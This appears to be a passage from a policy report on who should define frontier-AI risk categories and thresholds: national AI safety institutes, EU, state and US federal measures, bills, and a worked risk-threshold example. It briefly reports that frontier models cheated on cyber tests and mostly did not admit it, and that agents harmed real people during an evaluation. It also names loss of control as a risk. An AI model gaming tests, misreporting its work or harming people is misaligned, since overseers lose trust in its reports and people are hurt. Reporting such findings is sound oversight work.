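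Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project security theatre. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* summarises her view that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Phillips's design suggests a partial reply, since a model might help someone combine pieces of public information into something dangerous, and the NNSA knows better than a company which pieces matter. But the agency's results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude could help.

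The classifier is good evidence that a state can contribute knowledge a company lacks, but it doesn't show that the state needs to choose the whole list of risk categories. The NNSA's expertise shaped one of Anthropic's safeguards without changing the company's categories. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, not nuclear ones.

Relying on the state also carries a political risk. O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that the Trump administration had told all US agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and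 its uses of Anthropic technology. The dispute had nothing to do with the classifier, but when only one agency can test for a danger, a dispute with that agency can prevent the testing.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for other categories. In biology, Anthropic built many of its tests with private specialists such as SecureBio. In cybersecurity, a state may have better equipment as well as secret intelligence. Anthropic worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory whose physical test systems were more realistic than anything an AI company would have. Anthropic concluded that neither side could have done the experiments alone, which is a better argument for cooperation than for government control of the categories.

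### Comparing companies

Different developers' results are hard to compare. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used those available in 2023 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two models that cross their companies' thresholds may therefore differ considerably in how dangerous they are. Companies also can't usually test a rival's model before release. The UK government has noted that competition law and trade secrets limit what companies can tell each other, and suggested that AISI could act as a trusted intermediary.

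An evaluator that tests different companies' models can find problems they share. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models during cyber tests. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when questioned. If one company had found this in its own model, readers might have blamed that company's training, but the same behaviour in all five suggests a wider problem.

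Comparisons like this depend on every model facing the same test, but a government need not choose it. Major companies already share a virology test from SecureBio through the Frontier Model Forum. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 48% on that test, while human experts averaged 22%. But each company runs such tests on its own models with its own prompts and tools, and better prompts can raise a score. A single tester can partly control for this, though the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it too must decide how much effort to spend drawing out each model's abilities, and that unequal effort would distort its comparisons.

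### Who should answer for the choice

When a developer decides that a cyberattack costing $10 billion is too small to count, it is making a judgment about how much harm matters, not a technical finding. Most of the people affected by that judgment are not the company's customers or shareholders, and they have no say over its leaders, though they can vote out a government. In its founding paper for AISI, the UK government argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations".

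Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. In its July 2026 policy, it says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, deciding which companies had to make a safety case and whether each case was good enough. Anthropic expects this might take the form of national regulation, with auditors and standards bodies filling the gap for now. The proposal is more about who judges safety cases than who picks the risks, but a body that can reject a case because it ignores a danger has considerable influence over which risks developers address.

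AISI is only partly accountable to voters. It belongs to a government department whose ministers answer to Parliament, but it keeps much of its work confidential, and voters can't judge work they can't see. On AISI's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that AISI still could not compel companies to share their models. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for letting ministers choose broad categories in public than for letting officials choose them in confidential research plans.

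In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) publicly reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work. That is a reasonable standard of openness, though a private developer could also meet it.

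### Slow, unoriginal or too cautious?

Critics can object that officials will move too slowly when a new model may appear every few weeks. This objection is partly weakened by the record of AISI, which added new harms within a year and prepares its tests before a model arrives. Companies can also be slow, as with OpenAI's long-delayed rewrite of its framework. But thorough testing takes time, and a government without legal powers has to accept what a company offers. The US centre had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two to three days of hands-on testing for biological threats, whereas AISI's most demanding tier of testing takes several weeks. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier, similar versions of a model, but nobody yet knows how similar they need to be.

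Officials may also end up copying the companies' categories. AISI consulted industry as well as academics before setting its first agenda, and its list overlaps heavily with the developers' lists. Some of that overlap is harmless, because any competent body would include biological weapons. AISI's work on biased advice and criminal misuse also shows that it can depart from the companies' choices. CAISI gives the objection more support, because a government that limits its evaluator to cyber, biological, chemical and other easily demonstrated threats gains an independent check on those dangers but little protection against risks the companies overlook.

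A third worry is that officials lose little when they raise a false alarm. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest and most powerful models. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that, according to the company, the government had cited national security concerns without specifying them. The decision harmed Anthropic and its customers, whether or not it was justified.

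Developers have the opposite problem, because a company loses sales over a false alarm, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. It's not obvious that excessive caution is the worse mistake when the possible harm is a pandemic. In the June order, the administration also used its power to take a model off the market, which is different from the power to choose what to test. AISI can be wrong about a category without stopping anyone's release. It relies on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid careless warnings but could also discourage it from giving warnings that companies would rather not hear.

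## The case for fixing the categories in law

AISI can choose its own risk categories, but developers don't have to adopt them and can rewrite their own lists whenever they like. Supporters of legislation argue that only a binding category stops a company from dropping a risk, and that only a public process gives anyone the authority to decide which harms count.

Even developers acting in good faith might drop risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all kept some freedom to loosen their commitments if rivals are less careful. A law binds the rivals too, which removes much of the reason for loosening.

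The argument about authority has gained support in Washington. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations in a letter asking the US Senate that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs made the same case that November, when she and two colleagues outlined a bill. "No industry gets to police itself," she said (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

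These arguments support binding rules in general, and a legislature can bind companies on some points while leaving others open. It could name the harms, state how severe an outcome must be to count, set the capability threshold or prescribe the test. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have mostly named harms and left the thresholds and tests to developers.

### Europe names four risks

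The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect on the market must come from the models' wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Almost any serious harm could fit this definition, so it gives a tester little guidance.

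The Act's starting point for deciding which models the duties cover is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

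The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, makes the phrase easier to apply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** the model enables a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, for instance by significantly lowering the skill an attacker needs.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
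- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

This list is a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. That could be an improvement, because Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' own frameworks included almost no commitment to search for unlisted risks.

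Developers still do most of the defining after that. Each signatory writes its own safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models are "acceptable", and decides what acceptable means. For every risk, it describes how the harm could come about and sets measurable tiers, usually based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also explains which tiers it will accept, leaves a safety margin, chooses tests and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. In most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the code, leaves placeholder sections for the developer to complete.

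A developer can also leave a listed risk without graded tiers, as OpenAI did for harmful manipulation. The AI Office would then have to press the developer to add them.

The code has a weaker claim to democratic authority than the Act does. Elected politicians adopted the phrase "systemic risk", but independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the chapter that names the four risks. The experts' *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* describes the code as voluntary. Companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts, so the process was fairly open, but no parliament voted on the list.

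Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risk under the EU AI Act, but it has more room to argue about which risks count as systemic.

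### What Brussels can now enforce

These duties applied for a year with no penalty for ignoring them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company for refusing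 a request for information. The rules apply wherever the developer has its headquarters.

These powers give a public body a way to challenge a developer's tiers. A company that sets its top cyber tier implausibly high might have to explain itself to a regulator that can run its own tests. But the regulator is reacting to a threshold the developer wrote, and the powers are only four months old.

### California and New York count casualties

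California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is more specific than the EU about how bad an outcome must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

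- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves gaps. A hundred separate extortion schemes costing $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would count as catastrophic. The clause on cyberattacks does not clearly cover a criminal gang that directs a model closely at every step, although both of OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds could apply to that model. The law also has no category for manipulation.

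Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework. They choose the capability thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. Ziosi and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom.

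California had earlier considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop a risk quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's list of harms also applies regardless of what the company's own policy covers. For example, Anthropic's main safety policy has no capability threshold for cyberattack, but the separate framework it published to comply with SB 53 covers cyber offence. This is probably the best American evidence for fixing categories in law, though Anthropic wrote the tiers in that framework.

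New York retreated in a similar way. As the legislature first passed it in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as already replicated in New York, after a years-long lobbying battle in California. Companies had a great deal of influence over both laws, so a public process doesn't necessarily take the choice out of their hands, but it does let voters see what their representatives gave up.

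Illinois has since passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in these states and in bills elsewhere. If so, American states agree mainly that companies should disclose their thresholds, and they agree much less on what those thresholds should be.

### Washington's secret threshold

The federal government has no comparable statute. It relies instead on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

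The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

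Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. It lets a company ask whether a model still in development is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The company and the government can choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The public may wait longer for the model, since the 30 days come before this limited release.

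Companies had pushed for a shorter period. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order goes further than the European and state laws by putting a public official in charge of a capability threshold, but it does so only for cyberattack. A model that could help a terrorist make a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

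Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August. Axios, quoted by Techdirt, reported from three sources that the White House did not plan to publish it, although officials had invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies there. In an October article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, such as Britain's.

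The administration has continued to make demands of developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Is this licensing?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but the American public lost access too. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

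OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when it announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners instead of releasing the model openly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

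Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who got access first. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while PYMNTS reported that the administration would initially decide who got access. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

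An ordinary licensing system requires a company to apply before it sells a product. Officials can refuse on grounds set out in law, and a company that sells without approval faces a penalty. The events of June and July had some of these features. OpenAI, which had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, showed the government its plans before launch and waited for approval to release the model widely. But no law required OpenAI to ask. Anthropic had already released Fable when the government acted, so the government was recalling a product rather than refusing an application.

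The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they should not count as independent support. The charge comes from the right as well as from the administration's left-wing opponents. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, the author recalls warning in early June that the order was really creating an involuntary approval system. The treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 that month seemed to bear out the warning.

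The main argument on the other side is legal. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that the order itself could bind anyone. But the government already had export controls and didn't need the order to act against Anthropic, so a company deciding whether to "volunteer" has to consider every power the government holds.

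The charge is therefore mostly right about how the system worked in the summer of 2026, although no formal licence exists. The evidence comes largely from two companies over a few weeks. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell whether later launches followed the same pattern.

In some ways the arrangement is worse than a formal licence, because licence applicants normally know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in Transformer, called the system arbitrary and "post-hoc", while agreeing that government should be able to block unsafe releases. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, in Axios, described a series of interventions against particular companies without clear rules. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this discretion to favour a political ally. For example, before an election officials could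 count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done so, but the public couldn't easily find out if they had.

These critics generally want Congress to put the power into statute, and few want to abolish it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

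### Who would choose under the three bills?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

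| Bill | Status | Who tests models | What the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, later revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

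The SAFE AI Act would move the most decisions to the government. A government that sets safety standards also has to decide which dangers they address and how much capability is too much. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The bill would let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers have tracked the risk from such research for years, but they have set the limits themselves.

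Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would give the regulator similar influence in a different way, because whoever grants approval decides what an applicant must show. Private organisations would do the testing, so their choice of methods would matter too. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Congress could fix much of what critics dislike about that approach by also requiring public criteria and a right of appeal.

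The FRONTIER Act is closest to California's law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Its sponsors wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Without binding federal safety standards, companies would probably keep setting most of their own thresholds, with outsiders checking their work.

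All three bills leave much of the detailed work to officials, auditors or companies. That is sensible, since few members of Congress could write a good threshold for virology. But any particular threshold would then have only indirect democratic authority, because voters would elect the legislators who created the regulator, and the regulator or a company would decide what a model may do.

The SAFE AI Act also shows how slowly legislation can take effect. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after it first previewed GPT-5.6.

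### Rigid definitions, rough proxies and secret tests

Delay is part of a broader objection that a legislature will fix the wrong definition and then struggle to change it. According to Ziosi, governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that requiring transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

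This is a strong objection to putting capability thresholds in a statute, given how quickly OpenAI replaces its tests, but a weaker one to naming harms. Mass poisoning and attacks on hospitals will still be bad in five years, whatever models can do by then. Legislators can also put the lasting parts in the statute and the changeable parts in a document that is easier to revise, as the EU did with its code. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of its definitions every year. The drawback of this flexibility is that unelected people make more of the decisions.

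A second complaint concerns the measures that lawmakers use to decide which models to regulate. Training compute is the most common, and engineers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The standard formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. The same model would therefore face extra duties in Europe and none in California, although it is equally dangerous in both places.

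Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model reason for longer when someone uses it. Both can make a model more capable without much more training.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a developer knows its model's compute figure before it tests anything, and that officials can check the figure fairly easily. The threshold also determines only which models get a closer look, not which harms count or whether a model is safe. In the EU, a developer can dispute the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The US order instead measures cyber capability directly. This is better in principle, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it.

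The American approach has the opposite weakness, since neither the public nor most developers can see the criteria. The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret, as AISI does, partly because some would reveal how intelligence agencies attack computer networks. These reasons don't justify hiding the rest of the framework. OpenAI publishes a description of its Critical threshold for cyberattack without giving attackers anything useful. The government could also describe its thresholds, publish its deadlines and explain how to challenge a decision.

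### When the list protects the company

A list of categories in law can restrict the government as well as companies. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

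Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

The numbers in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, but they determine when the government may act rather than which dangers a company must write about. Under the draft's list, as Politico described it, the government could not block a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon or manipulate an election. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

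Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. It also had reason to want the government's grounds in writing, because it had lost two models for more than two weeks over security concerns that it said officials had not specified. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want their bill to be a floor that states can build on. A list that sets a floor for companies' duties can safely be short, because a company or a state can add to it. But when the list limits the government's power to intervene, the government cannot use that power against a danger missing from the list until Congress amends the law.

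## The case for dividing the work

Even the strictest of the bills before Congress would leave many details to officials, auditors or companies. Some researchers would divide the work this way on purpose, because the four decisions require different strengths. Deciding which harms count and how much risk the public should accept takes political authority. Setting a capability threshold takes knowledge of the model and of the people who might misuse it. Building a test takes technical skill, and whoever announces the result should preferably have nothing to gain from it.

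No single organisation has everything needed to define risk categories, and even the relevant facts are split between companies and governments. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Governments have intelligence about society's weak points and how many attackers there are, what they can do and what they want. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Risk Tiers* that bodies such as AISI supply information about threats to supplement the companies' own tests.

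### Starting from the risk

Koessler and her co-authors, who all worked at GovAI, propose a way to connect the political decision to the technical ones:

1. Set a risk threshold for a given harm.
2. Build a risk model, a map of the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Use the map to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without extra safeguards. This level becomes the capability threshold.
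4. Test the model and decide mainly by whether it has reached the capability threshold.

Other industries have long taken the first step, setting limits on acceptable risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

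Companies in those industries usually estimate the risk and compare it with the limit directly. Koessler and colleagues don't think AI developers can rely on this yet, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the reasons models fail are poorly understood. Test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates, so they recommend making most decisions by capability thresholds, which risk thresholds should inform but not dictate. GovAI likewise advised the US government that comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold should not determine whether a company releases a model.

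Even when estimates are this poor, setting a risk threshold can help a developer treat different risks consistently. A developer that writes its cyber and biology thresholds separately could accept far more danger from one than from the other without noticing, whereas a risk threshold can express both in expected deaths or dollars. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a result and then decide that the risk was acceptable. The company can still lower its estimate instead, so some of the temptation to adjust the limit becomes a temptation to adjust the estimate.

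The proposal also leaves companies considerable freedom. A developer could keep a capability threshold even after finding that it allows too much risk, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the developer has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Both reasons can be sensible, but a company in a hurry would also give them.

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. Setting a threshold means deciding how much a life is worth, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the probabilities are unknown. Expertise does little to settle these questions. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators in other fields accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

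British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of ten gaps they listed in the UK's AI safety rules was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. California's law partly addresses this gap by defining how severe a catastrophe must be, but it doesn't specify what chance of one is too high.

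### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a regulator decides that one model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Attacks that would have happened without the model don't count. A very simple risk model multiplies four quantities:

added yearly risk ≈ groups × share past safeguards × added success × chance of a huge loss

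| Quantity | Invented value | Who probably knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try to use the model for a major attack each year | 20 | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Share of them that get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | The developer |
| Chance that a successful break-in costs over $1 billion | 1 in 100 | Government, insurers and infrastructure operators |
| Added success: how much the model raises a group's chance of breaking in | To be worked out | Evaluators |

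The limit is 0.001, and 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 is 0.02, so the added success can be at most 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The developer can't measure this directly, because it can't give the model to criminals. It can instead test whether the model can carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. If experts judge that every 10 percentage points of success on the range correspond to 1 extra percentage point of success for real criminals, the capability threshold is a 50% success rate on the range.

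The testers run the model 40 times, and it takes over the network in 12 runs (30%). That implies 3 points of added success and an added yearly risk of 6 in 10,000, below the limit of 10 in 10,000. Forty runs is a small sample, but the true success rate is probably between about 18% and 45%, which is still below the threshold.

The weakest step is the conversion from scores on the range to success in the real world. If 10 points on the range correspond to 2 points of real success instead of 1, the capability threshold falls to 25%. The same 12 successes would then put the model over the threshold, with an added risk of 12 in 10,000. Running the test a thousand more times would measure the score on the range more precisely, but it wouldn't show which conversion is right. The number of attackers is also uncertain. If there are 50 groups instead of 20, the threshold falls to 20% under the original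 conversion.

A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the more lenient conversion. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to break a risk into stages and have separate assessors judge each one. For a biological weapon, one assessor might judge how much the model helps someone come up with the idea, another how much it helps them get materials, and others the later stages up to the weapon's release. Because each assessor would see only one stage, none could easily steer the overall risk estimate.

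The baseline is also a problem, because "without the model" could mean a world with no AI or one in which criminals already use rival companies' models. Under the second definition, a model adds little risk if its rivals are equally dangerous, so every company could excuse its own carelessness by pointing to the others. A regulator would have to set both the baseline and the limit.

Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are among the easier risks to estimate numerically, because organisations already report attacks and small harms from AI will probably show up before large ones. The severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate, since the possible outcomes vary widely. Where numerical estimates are impractical, they would base risk tiers on representative scenarios, with partial versions of a disaster marking the lower tiers. A government that followed their advice would have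 numerical limits for some categories and written descriptions for others.

### Testers outside government

The people who run the cyber range do not have to work for the developer or the government. METR and Apollo Research both test frontier models, and Apollo focuses on whether a model deceives the people overseeing it. SaferAI mostly assesses how companies manage risk.

SaferAI could score twelve companies' frameworks without permission because the frameworks were public. METR and Apollo usually need an invitation, since only the developer can give them access to a closed model before release. OpenAI chose both for its assessments from inside the company. A developer that doesn't like a tester's work can invite someone else next time.

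Payment could make that problem worse, since a tester that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. As of 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic's draft bill would ban results-based pay, the most direct incentive to favor a developer, but testers could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

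The agreement with the developer also affects what testers may publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it came out. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't know what the report would have contained without it.

Outside testing can still be valuable under these conditions. When Irregular tested Astra in 2026, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so outsiders could tell that the evidence for the Critical rating was mixed, although OpenAI alone decided which evidence mattered more.

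### Shared methods

If organisations test models in different ways, nobody can compare their results. Governments have therefore begun to write common guidance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have also adopted evaluation software from AISI, a government institute.

In January 2026, the American centre published draft guidance on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: deciding what the evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The voluntary guidance is mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every need, but considers them useful when time, money or expertise is short. In the worked example,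 following this guidance would make the score of 12 out of 40 more trustworthy but do little to improve the conversion from that score to real attacks.

A second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), addresses that weak step more directly. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence".) It opened a consultation on November 24 about how to measure uplift, and NIST will take comments until February 22, 2027. The usual method is a trial in which only some people get the model. This works well for medicines, which stay the same during the study, but AI models may change several times during a trial, and so may the tools available to the comparison group. By the time researchers have a result, it may describe a model that few people still use.

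The International Network's first guidance, from July 2026, builds on the January draft with more specific advice for outside evaluators. AISI also describes separate papers by the network's members. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is good advice for anyone designing a test around a threshold, because a score that couldn't change the decision isn't worth much effort. Canada's institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details. Singapore's considers how to test a whole AI system as people use it, not just the model inside.

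Britain has gone furthest in calling for shared practices for developers as well as testers. On September 22, 2026, the prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its statement on best practice, in which it said it did not wish to mandate requirements. It wrote that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerged earlier, while companies were still developing a model. A test just before release comes too late for such risks. AISI plans to work out better practices with developers and others.

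It has been easier to agree on how to test than on thresholds. AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, brought together AI companies, SaferAI, the EU AI Office and people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes the meeting, notes that the various kinds of threshold still have no universally accepted definitions.

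### When everyone did their part

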